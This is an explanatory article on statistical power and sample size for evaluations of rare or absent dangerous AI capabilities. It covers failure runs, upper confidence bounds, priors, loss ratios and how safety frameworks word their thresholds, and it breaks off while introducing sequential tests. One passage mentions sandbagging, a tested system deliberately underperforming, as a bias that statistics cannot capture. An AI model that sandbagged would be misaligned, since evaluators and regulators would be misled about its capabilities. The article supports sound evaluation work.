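# Statistical power and sample size for evaluations of rare or absent AI capabilities

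## What a run of failures can and cannot show

Developers and government institutes test AI systems for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests produce few or no successes. How informative such a result is depends largely on the number of trials and on the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a capability of a given strength if it is there. Both are standard statistical ideas that medical researchers have long used to judge clinical trials that found no effect.

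A model that fails a task 50 times out of 50 may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is 2 percent, the chance of failure on any one attempt is 0.98, and the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.98 raised to the 50th power, or 36 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance of 50 straight failures drops to 0.5 percent. The same record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 10 percent but weak evidence against a rate of 2 percent.

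The calculation treats each independent attempt at a task as a trial. The success rate, written *p*, is the probability that one trial succeeds under a stated task, procedure and scoring rule. Evaluators have to state what counts as one attempt, because they do not all count the same thing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results from several developers. An OpenAI result is a count of repeated runs at one task. An Anthropic result is a count of tasks scored at "Pass@30", which treats a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts allowed ranges from 5 to 30, depending on the complexity of the challenge. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of independent attempts would solve a task at Pass@30 about 45 percent of the time, so one unsolved task under that rule means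 30 failed attempts. A result reported as "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero, because a small nonzero rate could have been rounded down.

Evaluators can also count too many trials, which makes their evidence look stronger than it is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply. This is one trial, because the prompts depend on each other.

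### Bounding one rate and comparing two groups

A hypothesis test turns a record of trials into a decision. The null hypothesis is the claim the evaluator tries to overturn, and the alternative hypothesis is the claim they hope to establish. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and the significance level, alpha, is the accepted probability of making one. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error, which has probability beta. Power is 1 minus beta. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* describes the usual settings, an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of 0.20, which give a power of 80 percent.

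Power can be calculated only for a specific alternative that is assumed to be true. In a comparison, this means specifying an effect size, which is how large the difference is. If one group succeeds 6 percent of the time and another 2 percent, the effect size can be expressed as a risk difference of 4 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3 or an odds ratio of about 3.1.

A set of failures might answer two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a single success rate lies below some limit. The other is whether two groups differ, for example a new model and an old one, or people working with and without an AI system. The distinction matters because false assurance, the mistake of concluding that a capability is absent or below the limit when it is not, is a different statistical error in each case.

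To bound a single rate, the evaluator picks a threshold rate, *p*0, and tests the null hypothesis that the true rate is at least *p*0. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* puts negative capability claims in this form. Suppose the threshold is 6 percent and the evaluator will declare the model's rate below it only after 50 failures in 50 trials. A model whose true rate is exactly 6 percent would fail all 50 trials 4.5 percent of the time, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. Wrongly declaring the rate below the threshold is a type I error, so alpha directly limits the probability of false assurance. If the evaluator had used the same 50 trials to claim a rate below 2 percent, alpha would have been 36 percent.

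Low power causes a different problem in this test, because it makes the evaluator more likely to withhold clearance from a model that should receive it. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent is well below the 6 percent threshold, but it has only a 60.5 percent chance of producing no successes in 50 trials. Otherwise, the evaluator fails to clear it. The developer loses time and money, but the error doesn't give anyone false reassurance.

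Reversing the same calculation gives an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. If the true success rate were 5.8 percent, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be 5 percent, so 5.8 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three gives 3/50, or 6 percent. The 95 percent confidence level means that, over many evaluations, bounds computed this way fall below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time.

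When an evaluation compares two models, the usual null hypothesis is "no difference", so a study with too few trials tends to miss a real difference. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 trials on an old model that never succeeds and 50 on a new model whose true success rate is 6 percent. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, computes how often a split at least this lopsided would arise if both models had the same rate. With a one-sided alpha of 5 percent and no successes for the old model, the new one needs at least five successes for the difference to be significant. A model with a 6 percent rate averages three successes in 50 trials and reaches five only 18 percent of the time, so the evaluator would find "no significant difference" in the other 82 percent of such studies.

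False assurance is now the type II error, which only power controls. Keeping alpha at 5 percent throughout gave no protection against it. Lowering alpha to 1 percent would have made false assurance more likely, because the new model would have needed even more successes for a significant result. An evaluator who saw four successes in 50 would be unlikely to call the capability absent, whatever the test result, but a reader given only that result would not know about the four successes.

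Kaur works through a similar contrast for AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives harmful output on 1 percent of prompts would have only a 0.5 percent chance of giving none across all 520, so a run with no harmful output is strong evidence against a rate that high. But 520 prompts are too few to compare two such low rates reliably, since they give only 22.6 percent power to detect that a successor has halved the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

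Clinical statisticians faced this problem when they wanted to show that two treatments were equally good. *Establishing Equivalence or Non Inferiority in Clinical Trials* calls it inadmissible to conclude equivalence from a non-significant result in a conventional test. The remedy is to reverse the hypotheses. The researcher names the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least that large. Wrongly declaring the treatments similar is then a type I error, so alpha limits its probability. An evaluator who compares two groups can do the same, but must name and defend the margin.

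### When a null result is evidence of absence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference. Their example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

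That 5 percent is also about how often a test at the conventional 5 percent level comes out significant when there is no difference. A non-significant result therefore had a probability of about 95 percent whether or not the difference existed, so it should not have changed anyone's belief about whether it did.

A null result is evidence against a capability to the extent that the result would be improbable if the capability were present. People sometimes take the title of Altman and Bland's article to mean that a null result can never count as evidence, but Altman and Bland wrote that researchers can never prove the absence of a relation and should, when necessary, look for evidence against it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the null result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. Multiplying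 the prior odds that the capability is present by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

The table compares several possible success rates with a rate of exactly zero, given 50 failures in 50 trials. The last column is based on even odds between each rate and zero before the trials.

| Success rate if the capability is present | Chance of 50 failures | Probability that it is present, after the 50 failures |
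|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 48.7% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Conventional power is a modest standard for ruling out something dangerous. In a comparison of two groups, a non-significant result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − power) / (1 − alpha), which is 0.21 at the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent alpha. An evaluator who began at even odds should still put the probability of a real difference, of the size the study was designed to detect, at about 17 percent.

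The evidence weakens further when the reassuring hypothesis is a low rate rather than zero. Kaur compares an unacceptable rate with one half as large, and clean trials distinguish the two much less well when the behaviour is rarer. With 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio between rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent is 0.07, which cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. Between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, so the same record barely changes the odds.

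An evaluator can get a smaller ratio by running more trials or by using a better procedure. In Kaur's invented example, a testing campaign draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign draws none from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark that draws harmful output on 0.1 percent of prompts from unsafe models and 0.05 percent from acceptable ones would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harmful output, to match that. A campaign that succeeded against 90 percent of both kinds of model would be worthless as evidence. To measure a campaign's success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator needs a positive control, a system known to have the capability, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

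### Why no number of failures proves a rate of zero

No finite run of failures can establish that the success rate is zero, though a single success refutes that claim if the scoring is sound. However many trials the evaluator runs, some positive rate is small enough to make an unbroken run of failures likely. After a million failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3 in a million. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, a million trials would all fail 90 percent of the time, but 100 million attempts by users would produce about ten successes.

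This limit applies to every claim of absence. Evaluators can work around it by replacing "cannot" with "succeeds less often than *p*0", which a finite number of trials can support. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, offers biologists the same choice. Equivalence tests and confidence intervals address the absence of a meaningful effect, while likelihood ratios and Bayes factors address the absence of any effect. Even with a likelihood ratio, though, the result depends on which positive rate the evaluator compares with zero, as the table shows.

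### What the rate belongs to

Kaur points out that a model's observed success rate depends on more than the model. It also depends on the threat the evaluators have in mind, how they sample and score the model's answers, and their elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and effort they use to bring out what a system can do. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers as harmful raises the rate with no change to the model.

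Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case from the early cybersecurity tests. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when it had several. Ten thousand more trials with the original set-up would have narrowed the confidence interval around 5 percent but would not have shown what the model could do with better scaffolding.

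Statistical error rates, such as an alpha of 5 percent, do not cover mistakes of this kind. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* uses the terms "type I" and "type II" only for errors that arise by chance, and notes that errors from bias are hard to detect and usually impossible to quantify. Weak elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the tested system) are both biases in this sense.

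Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. Kaur holds that a run of failures can establish a bound. Both can be right, because they are describing different quantities. Kaur's bound applies to the success rate under the evaluator's procedure. Barnett and Thiergart mean what the system could do under any procedure, including ones not yet invented, and no number of trials can bound that. They do accept that, in principle, evaluators who are better than any likely attacker at eliciting a capability could learn something about misuse from failing to find it, but they doubt that current evaluators meet that condition.

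Concluding that a system lacks a capability because a procedure rarely succeeds therefore requires further evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a template for arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous. It combines the evaluation results with an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence that the evaluators followed best practice against sandbagging and under-elicitation. AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as the results approach the threshold for concern.

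## Choosing the success rate or effect that must be ruled out

Before testing, an evaluator has to make a claim such as "the model cannot find vulnerabilities in a power grid's software" specific enough to use in a calculation. They have to name the task, define a trial, describe the elicitation effort, and set the threshold rate and the tolerated error rates. The claim might become "After two weeks of work on prompts and tools, the model finds the planted flaw in fewer than 1 percent of independent four-hour runs." The evaluator would also state that they accept a 5 percent chance of making this claim when it is false, and how often they are willing to withhold it when the model's true rate is well below the threshold.

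Evaluators should choose the success rate or effect to rule out before seeing any results. An evaluator who has already recorded 50 failures in 50 trials knows that this result supports a threshold of about 6 percent, and may choose 6 percent for that reason. Kaur recommends that developers publish their target rates and decision criteria in advance to prevent this.

The threshold should depend on how people will use the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper bound on a model's score on a risk measure in a particular deployment. The developer first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work, elicits the best performance they can, and extrapolates from the result to the deployment.

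The deployment also determines how much elicitation is enough. For misuse by people, Redwood asks whether the red team (testers acting as attackers) is more capable than the attackers it represents. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not than the whole open-source community. Outsiders may publish better methods later, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation periodically.

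### From one attempt to many

Users may attempt a task far more often than evaluators do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success over 10,000 attempts.

The same formula gives a threshold rate. Suppose one success would do serious harm, and the developer wants the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts to stay below 5 percent. The success rate then has to be below about 0.0000051, or 1 in 195,000. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 584,000 trials without a success, or roughly 58 trials for each of the 10,000 attempts.

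| Later attempts | Threshold rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |
| 10,000 | 0.00051% | 584,040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000051% | 58.4 million |

The ratio of 58 to 1 depends only on the two percentages, so it stays the same however many attempts users make. A developer who would accept a 50 percent chance of at least one success still needs more than four trials per later attempt, and one who would accept only a 1 percent chance needs 298. Counting a campaign of 30 independent attempts as one trial doesn't reduce the total number of attempts needed. The threshold rises to 0.00015 per campaign and the developer needs only about 19,500 campaigns, but these still contain 584,000 attempts.

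*N* should cover the attempts people will make before the developer tests again or withdraws the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline once others have copied it, so the period that *N* covers has no natural end. They also note that AI might make attacks more frequent as well as more skilled. An evaluator who estimates *N* from past attacks would miss any increase in frequency.

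To compare people with and without an AI system, the evaluator has to choose an effect size, and can do so by converting each group's success rate into the chance that at least one person succeeds. Suppose 500 people would attempt something dangerous, and the system raises each person's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, but the chance that at least one person succeeds rises from 39 to 78 percent. A study designed around a margin of 5 percentage points, chosen because it looked small, could not detect this difference.

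### Weighing a missed capability against a needless delay

The 5 percent error rates above are conventions. Kaur instead derives a standard of evidence from the losses caused by two possible mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The loss ratio is the first loss divided by the second. The developer should release the model if the expected loss from releasing it is no greater than the expected loss from delaying it, which means the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 / loss ratio.

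Those are the odds after testing, which equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. The result therefore justifies release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

In Kaur's example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. If an unsafe model gives harmful output on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful output to reach that ratio. The table repeats the calculation for other priors and for a loss ratio of 10,000.

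| Prior probability that the model is unsafe | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 100 | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 917 |
| 10% | 478 | 1,393 |
| 50% | 915 | 1,829 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 2,265 |

At a loss ratio of 100, a developer who puts the prior at 1 percent could release the model after two clean trials, while a regulator who puts it at 50 percent would want 915. At that ratio, the rule allows release without testing if the prior is below about 1 percent. The prior matters much less when a mistake would be catastrophic. At a loss ratio of 10,000, raising the prior from 1 percent to 90 percent multiplies the required trials by about 2.5.

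Developers have an interest in choosing a low prior, and outsiders cannot check that prior unless developers disclose it. Kaur therefore wants laboratories to publish the loss ratio and prior odds with each null result. Laboratories could also publish the required number of trials for a range of priors, as in the table.

A clean record that bounds the rate below a threshold at the conventional 95 percent confidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 or lower when the evaluator compares the threshold rate with a rate of zero. If the evaluator starts from even odds, a ratio of 0.05 justifies release under the rule only if an unsafe release is at most 20 times as bad as a delay. Few people who worry about biological weapons would accept a figure as low as 20.

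An error in the loss ratio changes the required number of trials less than an error in the success rate does. In Kaur's example, multiplying the loss ratio by ten adds about 457 trials to the original 915. Dividing both success rates by ten raises the requirement to 9,204 trials, and dividing them by 100 raises it to 92,097.

### Setting the threshold where tests can detect a crossing

AI safety frameworks usually define a threshold as a level of danger, such as the ability to attack well-protected systems, before anyone specifies a success rate. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how the chance of noticing that a system has passed the threshold depends on where it is set.

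In the model, every system has a true level of danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the illustrations. The tests' sensitivity at each level is the rate at which they detect danger there. Evaluators use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. The model has no false alarms, so this estimate can be too low but never too high. If the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level is *S*, the chance that the tests fail to detect that the system has crossed the threshold is e^(−*S*).

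For example, suppose the danger threshold is 5, the system has reached 10, and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit of danger throughout. Total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's level is then 2.5, which gives an 8 percent chance of missing the crossing. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to build harder tests, that chance rises to 41 percent. Bova and colleagues find that placing the threshold beyond such a drop in sensitivity raises the chance of a miss above 80 percent, even in a scenario where the easier tests are four times as sensitive.

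They chose these numbers for illustration and acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is difficult to measure. But the model supports setting thresholds at a level that evaluators can test well, with good tests for higher levels too. A lower threshold gives the tests more chances to catch a system that has crossed it. If the tests are weak around the threshold, a null result is poor evidence that the system has not crossed it.

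### How current frameworks word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

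None of these definitions includes a success rate, so a model that manages such an attack once in ten attempts and one that manages it once in 10,000 could both fit the wording.

OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August, before it reached a final decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said after preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out the Critical level. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as equivalence trials do. But without a threshold rate and an error rate, nobody can say what ruling out that level would have required.

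OpenAI's wording may change, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In late November, OpenAI proposed capability limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a number, but it describes general ability rather than how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task.

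Anthropic also substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards that each required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that the company had become less certain about how to tell when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on Risk Reports and their external review.

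METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has drafted wording for such frameworks. It suggests that a catastrophic risk might be one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. These figures describe the severity of the harm. METR defines the cyber capability as "the ability to uplift cyberoffense capabilities to disable critical infrastructure at scale", again without a success rate.

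The UK AI Security Institute's inability template comes closer to a measurable threshold. Goemans and colleagues wrote it as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break that claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

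Evaluators can't test that directly, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text in a target system. The performance threshold on these exercises should separate the non-expert's level from the apprentice's. Ideally, Goemans and colleagues would set it by measuring how people at each level perform without the system, but they recognise that volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers.

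The template therefore leaves a number for the user to fill in. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* confirms that the paper does not consider which thresholds would be appropriate, and says that governments had agreed at a summit in Seoul to work on developing them.

### Numerical thresholds and false precision

The main reason to set a numerical threshold is that without a success rate or effect size, an evaluator cannot work out how many trials to run, and a reader cannot tell whether a null result was likely even if the capability was present. If the developer publishes the number in advance, it is also harder to lower the standard when a release date approaches.

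Goemans and colleagues nevertheless chose a qualitative threshold for the overall risk. They argue that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that linking test results to such a threshold would suggest a rigour the field lacks. They call a qualitative threshold the most intellectually honest option, but admit that it leaves much room for interpretation.

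The calculations above give this view some support. A developer who knows only that users will make between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts gets a threshold rate between 0.000051 and 0.00000051, and needs between 58,000 and 5.8 million clean trials. Stating a single threshold of 0.0000051 would hide that uncertainty. Even an exact limit on perplexity, however, could miss an increase in what a model can do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and fail to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

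The objection from Goemans and colleagues concerns the overall risk to society, which depends on attackers, defences and much else. It applies less to a threshold success rate on a stated task under a stated procedure, and their own template requires performance thresholds at that level. A developer can give a numerical threshold rate for the proxy task, publish the range of assumptions behind it, and argue separately that the task represents the real danger.

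Goemans and colleagues' template treats each claim in that wider argument as simply true or false. They suggest that future versions express doubt by giving each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities through to the conclusion. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure of each of four independent claims: that the tasks are good proxies, that the performance threshold is in the right place, that elicitation was adequate and that the success rate is below the threshold. The chance that all four are true is 66 percent. If further trials made the developer certain of the last claim, that chance would rise only to 73 percent.

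## How many trials are needed when no success is expected

Once an evaluator has chosen a threshold rate and a significance level, one inequality gives the smallest number of trials that could support the claim. A model whose success rate is exactly *p*0 fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*0)^*n*. To limit false assurance, the evaluator needs

(1 − *p*0)^*n* ≤ alpha.

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

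*n* ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − *p*0).

With a threshold of 1 percent and an alpha of 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the evaluator needs 299 trials and every one has to fail.

| Threshold rate | Straight failures needed, 95% confidence | Straight failures needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent requires only about 50 percent more.

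The rule of three is an approximation to this formula. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the 95 percent upper bound after *n* failures is about 3/*n*. The usual reference is a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations, but only for series of more than 30 patients. Above that size, the rule exceeds the exact bound by less than half a percentage point.

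Some statisticians would get 3.7/*n* from the same data. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses the upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves 2.5 percent in each tail. This limit is the rate that would produce no events with probability 0.025, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent then takes 368 trials. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a rate is too high can use the one-sided limit. Because "the 95 percent upper limit" could mean either, evaluators should state which one they used.

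### Exact and Bayesian upper bounds

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to records that contain successes. After *x* successes in *n* trials, the upper bound is the rate at which *x* or fewer successes would occur with probability alpha. With no successes, the bound is

1 − alpha^(1/*n*),

which is 0.997 percent after 299 failures. A single success among the 299 trials would raise it to 1.58 percent. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly. Its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

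A Bayesian evaluator instead starts with a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible success rates before testing, and updates it with the results. The upper bound is then the rate that the evaluator is 95 percent sure the model does not exceed. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly like adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data. After *n* failures and no successes, the prior updates to Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

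Two priors are common defaults. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), or about 3/(*n* + 1). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent and gives a bound of about 1.9/*n*.

| Straight failures | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 5.70% | 3.75% |
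| 299 | 0.997% | 0.994% | 0.640% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.0998% | 0.0640% |

Statisticians use both priors because they seem to carry little information, and after a few dozen successes and failures the choice between them would hardly matter. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice matters a great deal when there are no successes. A run of failures rules out high rates but barely distinguishes between rates close to zero, so the bound depends heavily on the prior's shape near zero. With a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior, an analyst can bring the bound as close to zero as they like by making *a* small enough.

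Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an older contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. A prior with a mean equal to the old rate and a 95 percent chance that the new rate is below 0.75 percent gives a bound of 0.11 percent. An evaluator could do the same for a new model that resembles a well-tested predecessor, but the bound would depend on the two models being alike, which is often in doubt.

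A prior that gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero has an even stronger effect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50 percent probability to the model being unable to do the task, and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over success rates from 0 to 100 percent. After *n* failures, the probability of a zero rate is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This reaches 95 percent after 18 failures, at which point the 95 percent upper bound is zero. The probability rises this quickly because half of the evenly spread portion is on rates above 50 percent, which 18 failures all but rule out. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 18 trials 98 percent of the time.

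Upper bounds also make poor forecasts. After 299 failures, a uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance of at least one success in the next 300 attempts, and the Jeffreys prior gives 29 percent. Treating the Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.997 percent as the actual rate gives 95 percent. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole distribution for such predictions, because a bound that is cautious in one calculation may not be in another.

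### Why ordinary error bars vanish at zero

Published error bars for AI benchmarks mostly rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For an observed success rate *p̂*, the usual 95 percent interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

If the model never succeeds, *p̂* is zero and so is everything under the square root, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the model has failed five times or 5,000. The same problem arises in medical studies. Jovanovic and Zalenski warned in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) that the common approximations cannot be applied when no adverse events are observed.

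Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such intervals on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use. Some had zero width, and others extended past 0 or 100 percent. To measure how often several kinds of interval contain the true rate, they drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent CLT interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. They cannot help when every trial fails, because resampling a record with no successes never produces a success.

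The 92.5 percent figure is too high for rare capabilities, because most of the simulated rates were far from zero. A model with a 1 percent success rate has a 37 percent chance of failing 100 trials in a row, and whenever that happens the interval misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 63 percent. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, coverage is below 10 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior or the Wilson score interval, which uses a normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. This is sensible advice for reporting benchmark scores, where an interval should contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time and be no wider than necessary. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know how often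 the method would clear a model whose rate is exactly at the threshold. The table gives one-sided 95 percent bounds.

| Method | Straight failures needed to put the bound at or below 1% | Chance of false assurance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 | 99% |
| Jeffreys prior | 191 | 14.7% |
| Wilson score | 268 | 6.8% |
| Uniform prior | 298 | 5.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 299 | 5.0% |

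The Bayesian bounds are right 95 percent of the time on average over rates drawn from their priors, but not at every rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as a prior, which favours the Bayesian method. When they used mismatched distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the CLT, although the CLT is a weak comparison when there are no successes. For a public claim that a dangerous capability is below a threshold, the Clopper-Pearson bound is safer and requires only one more trial than the uniform prior.

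### The chance that a safe model passes

Allowing no successes limits the test's power, which is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent threshold, has a 74 percent chance (0.999^299) of producing no successes in 299 trials and being cleared. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need a true rate of 0.075 percent or lower.

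Running more trials while still allowing no successes makes this worse. With 1,000 trials, the model with a rate of 0.1 percent passes only 37 percent of the time. To gain power, the evaluator has to add trials and allow some successes. An acceptance rule fixes both numbers in advance. For each number of successes allowed, the evaluator finds the smallest number of trials at which a model with a 1 percent rate would pass no more than 5 percent of the time.

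| Successes allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

Allowing one success takes 58 percent more trials and cuts the chance of needlessly withholding clearance from 26 percent to 8 percent. Models closer to the threshold remain hard to clear. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent would fail the test more than half the time even with 773 trials.

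It can be reasonable to pass a model that has succeeded at something dangerous, because a success can be consistent with a low rate. Kaur calculates that one harmful output in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5 percent over a rate of 1 percent by a factor of 6.8, because a model with the higher rate would usually have produced more harmful outputs. The same result favours a rate of 0.1 percent over 0.05 percent by a factor of 1.5.

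A success that others can reproduce shows that the capability is not absent. An evaluator who uses the 473-trial rule and sees one success can therefore claim only that the success rate is below 1 percent. If even one success would be intolerable, the 1 percent threshold was too high.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of trials in advance can waste trials when the answer becomes clear early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator weigh the evidence after every trial. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (Chang, 2026) describes it as a test between two specific hypotheses, so the evaluator has to choose a second rate as well as the threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent and the second rate is 0.1 percent, the evaluator tracks how much more probable the results so far would be at 0.1 percent than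 at 1 percent.

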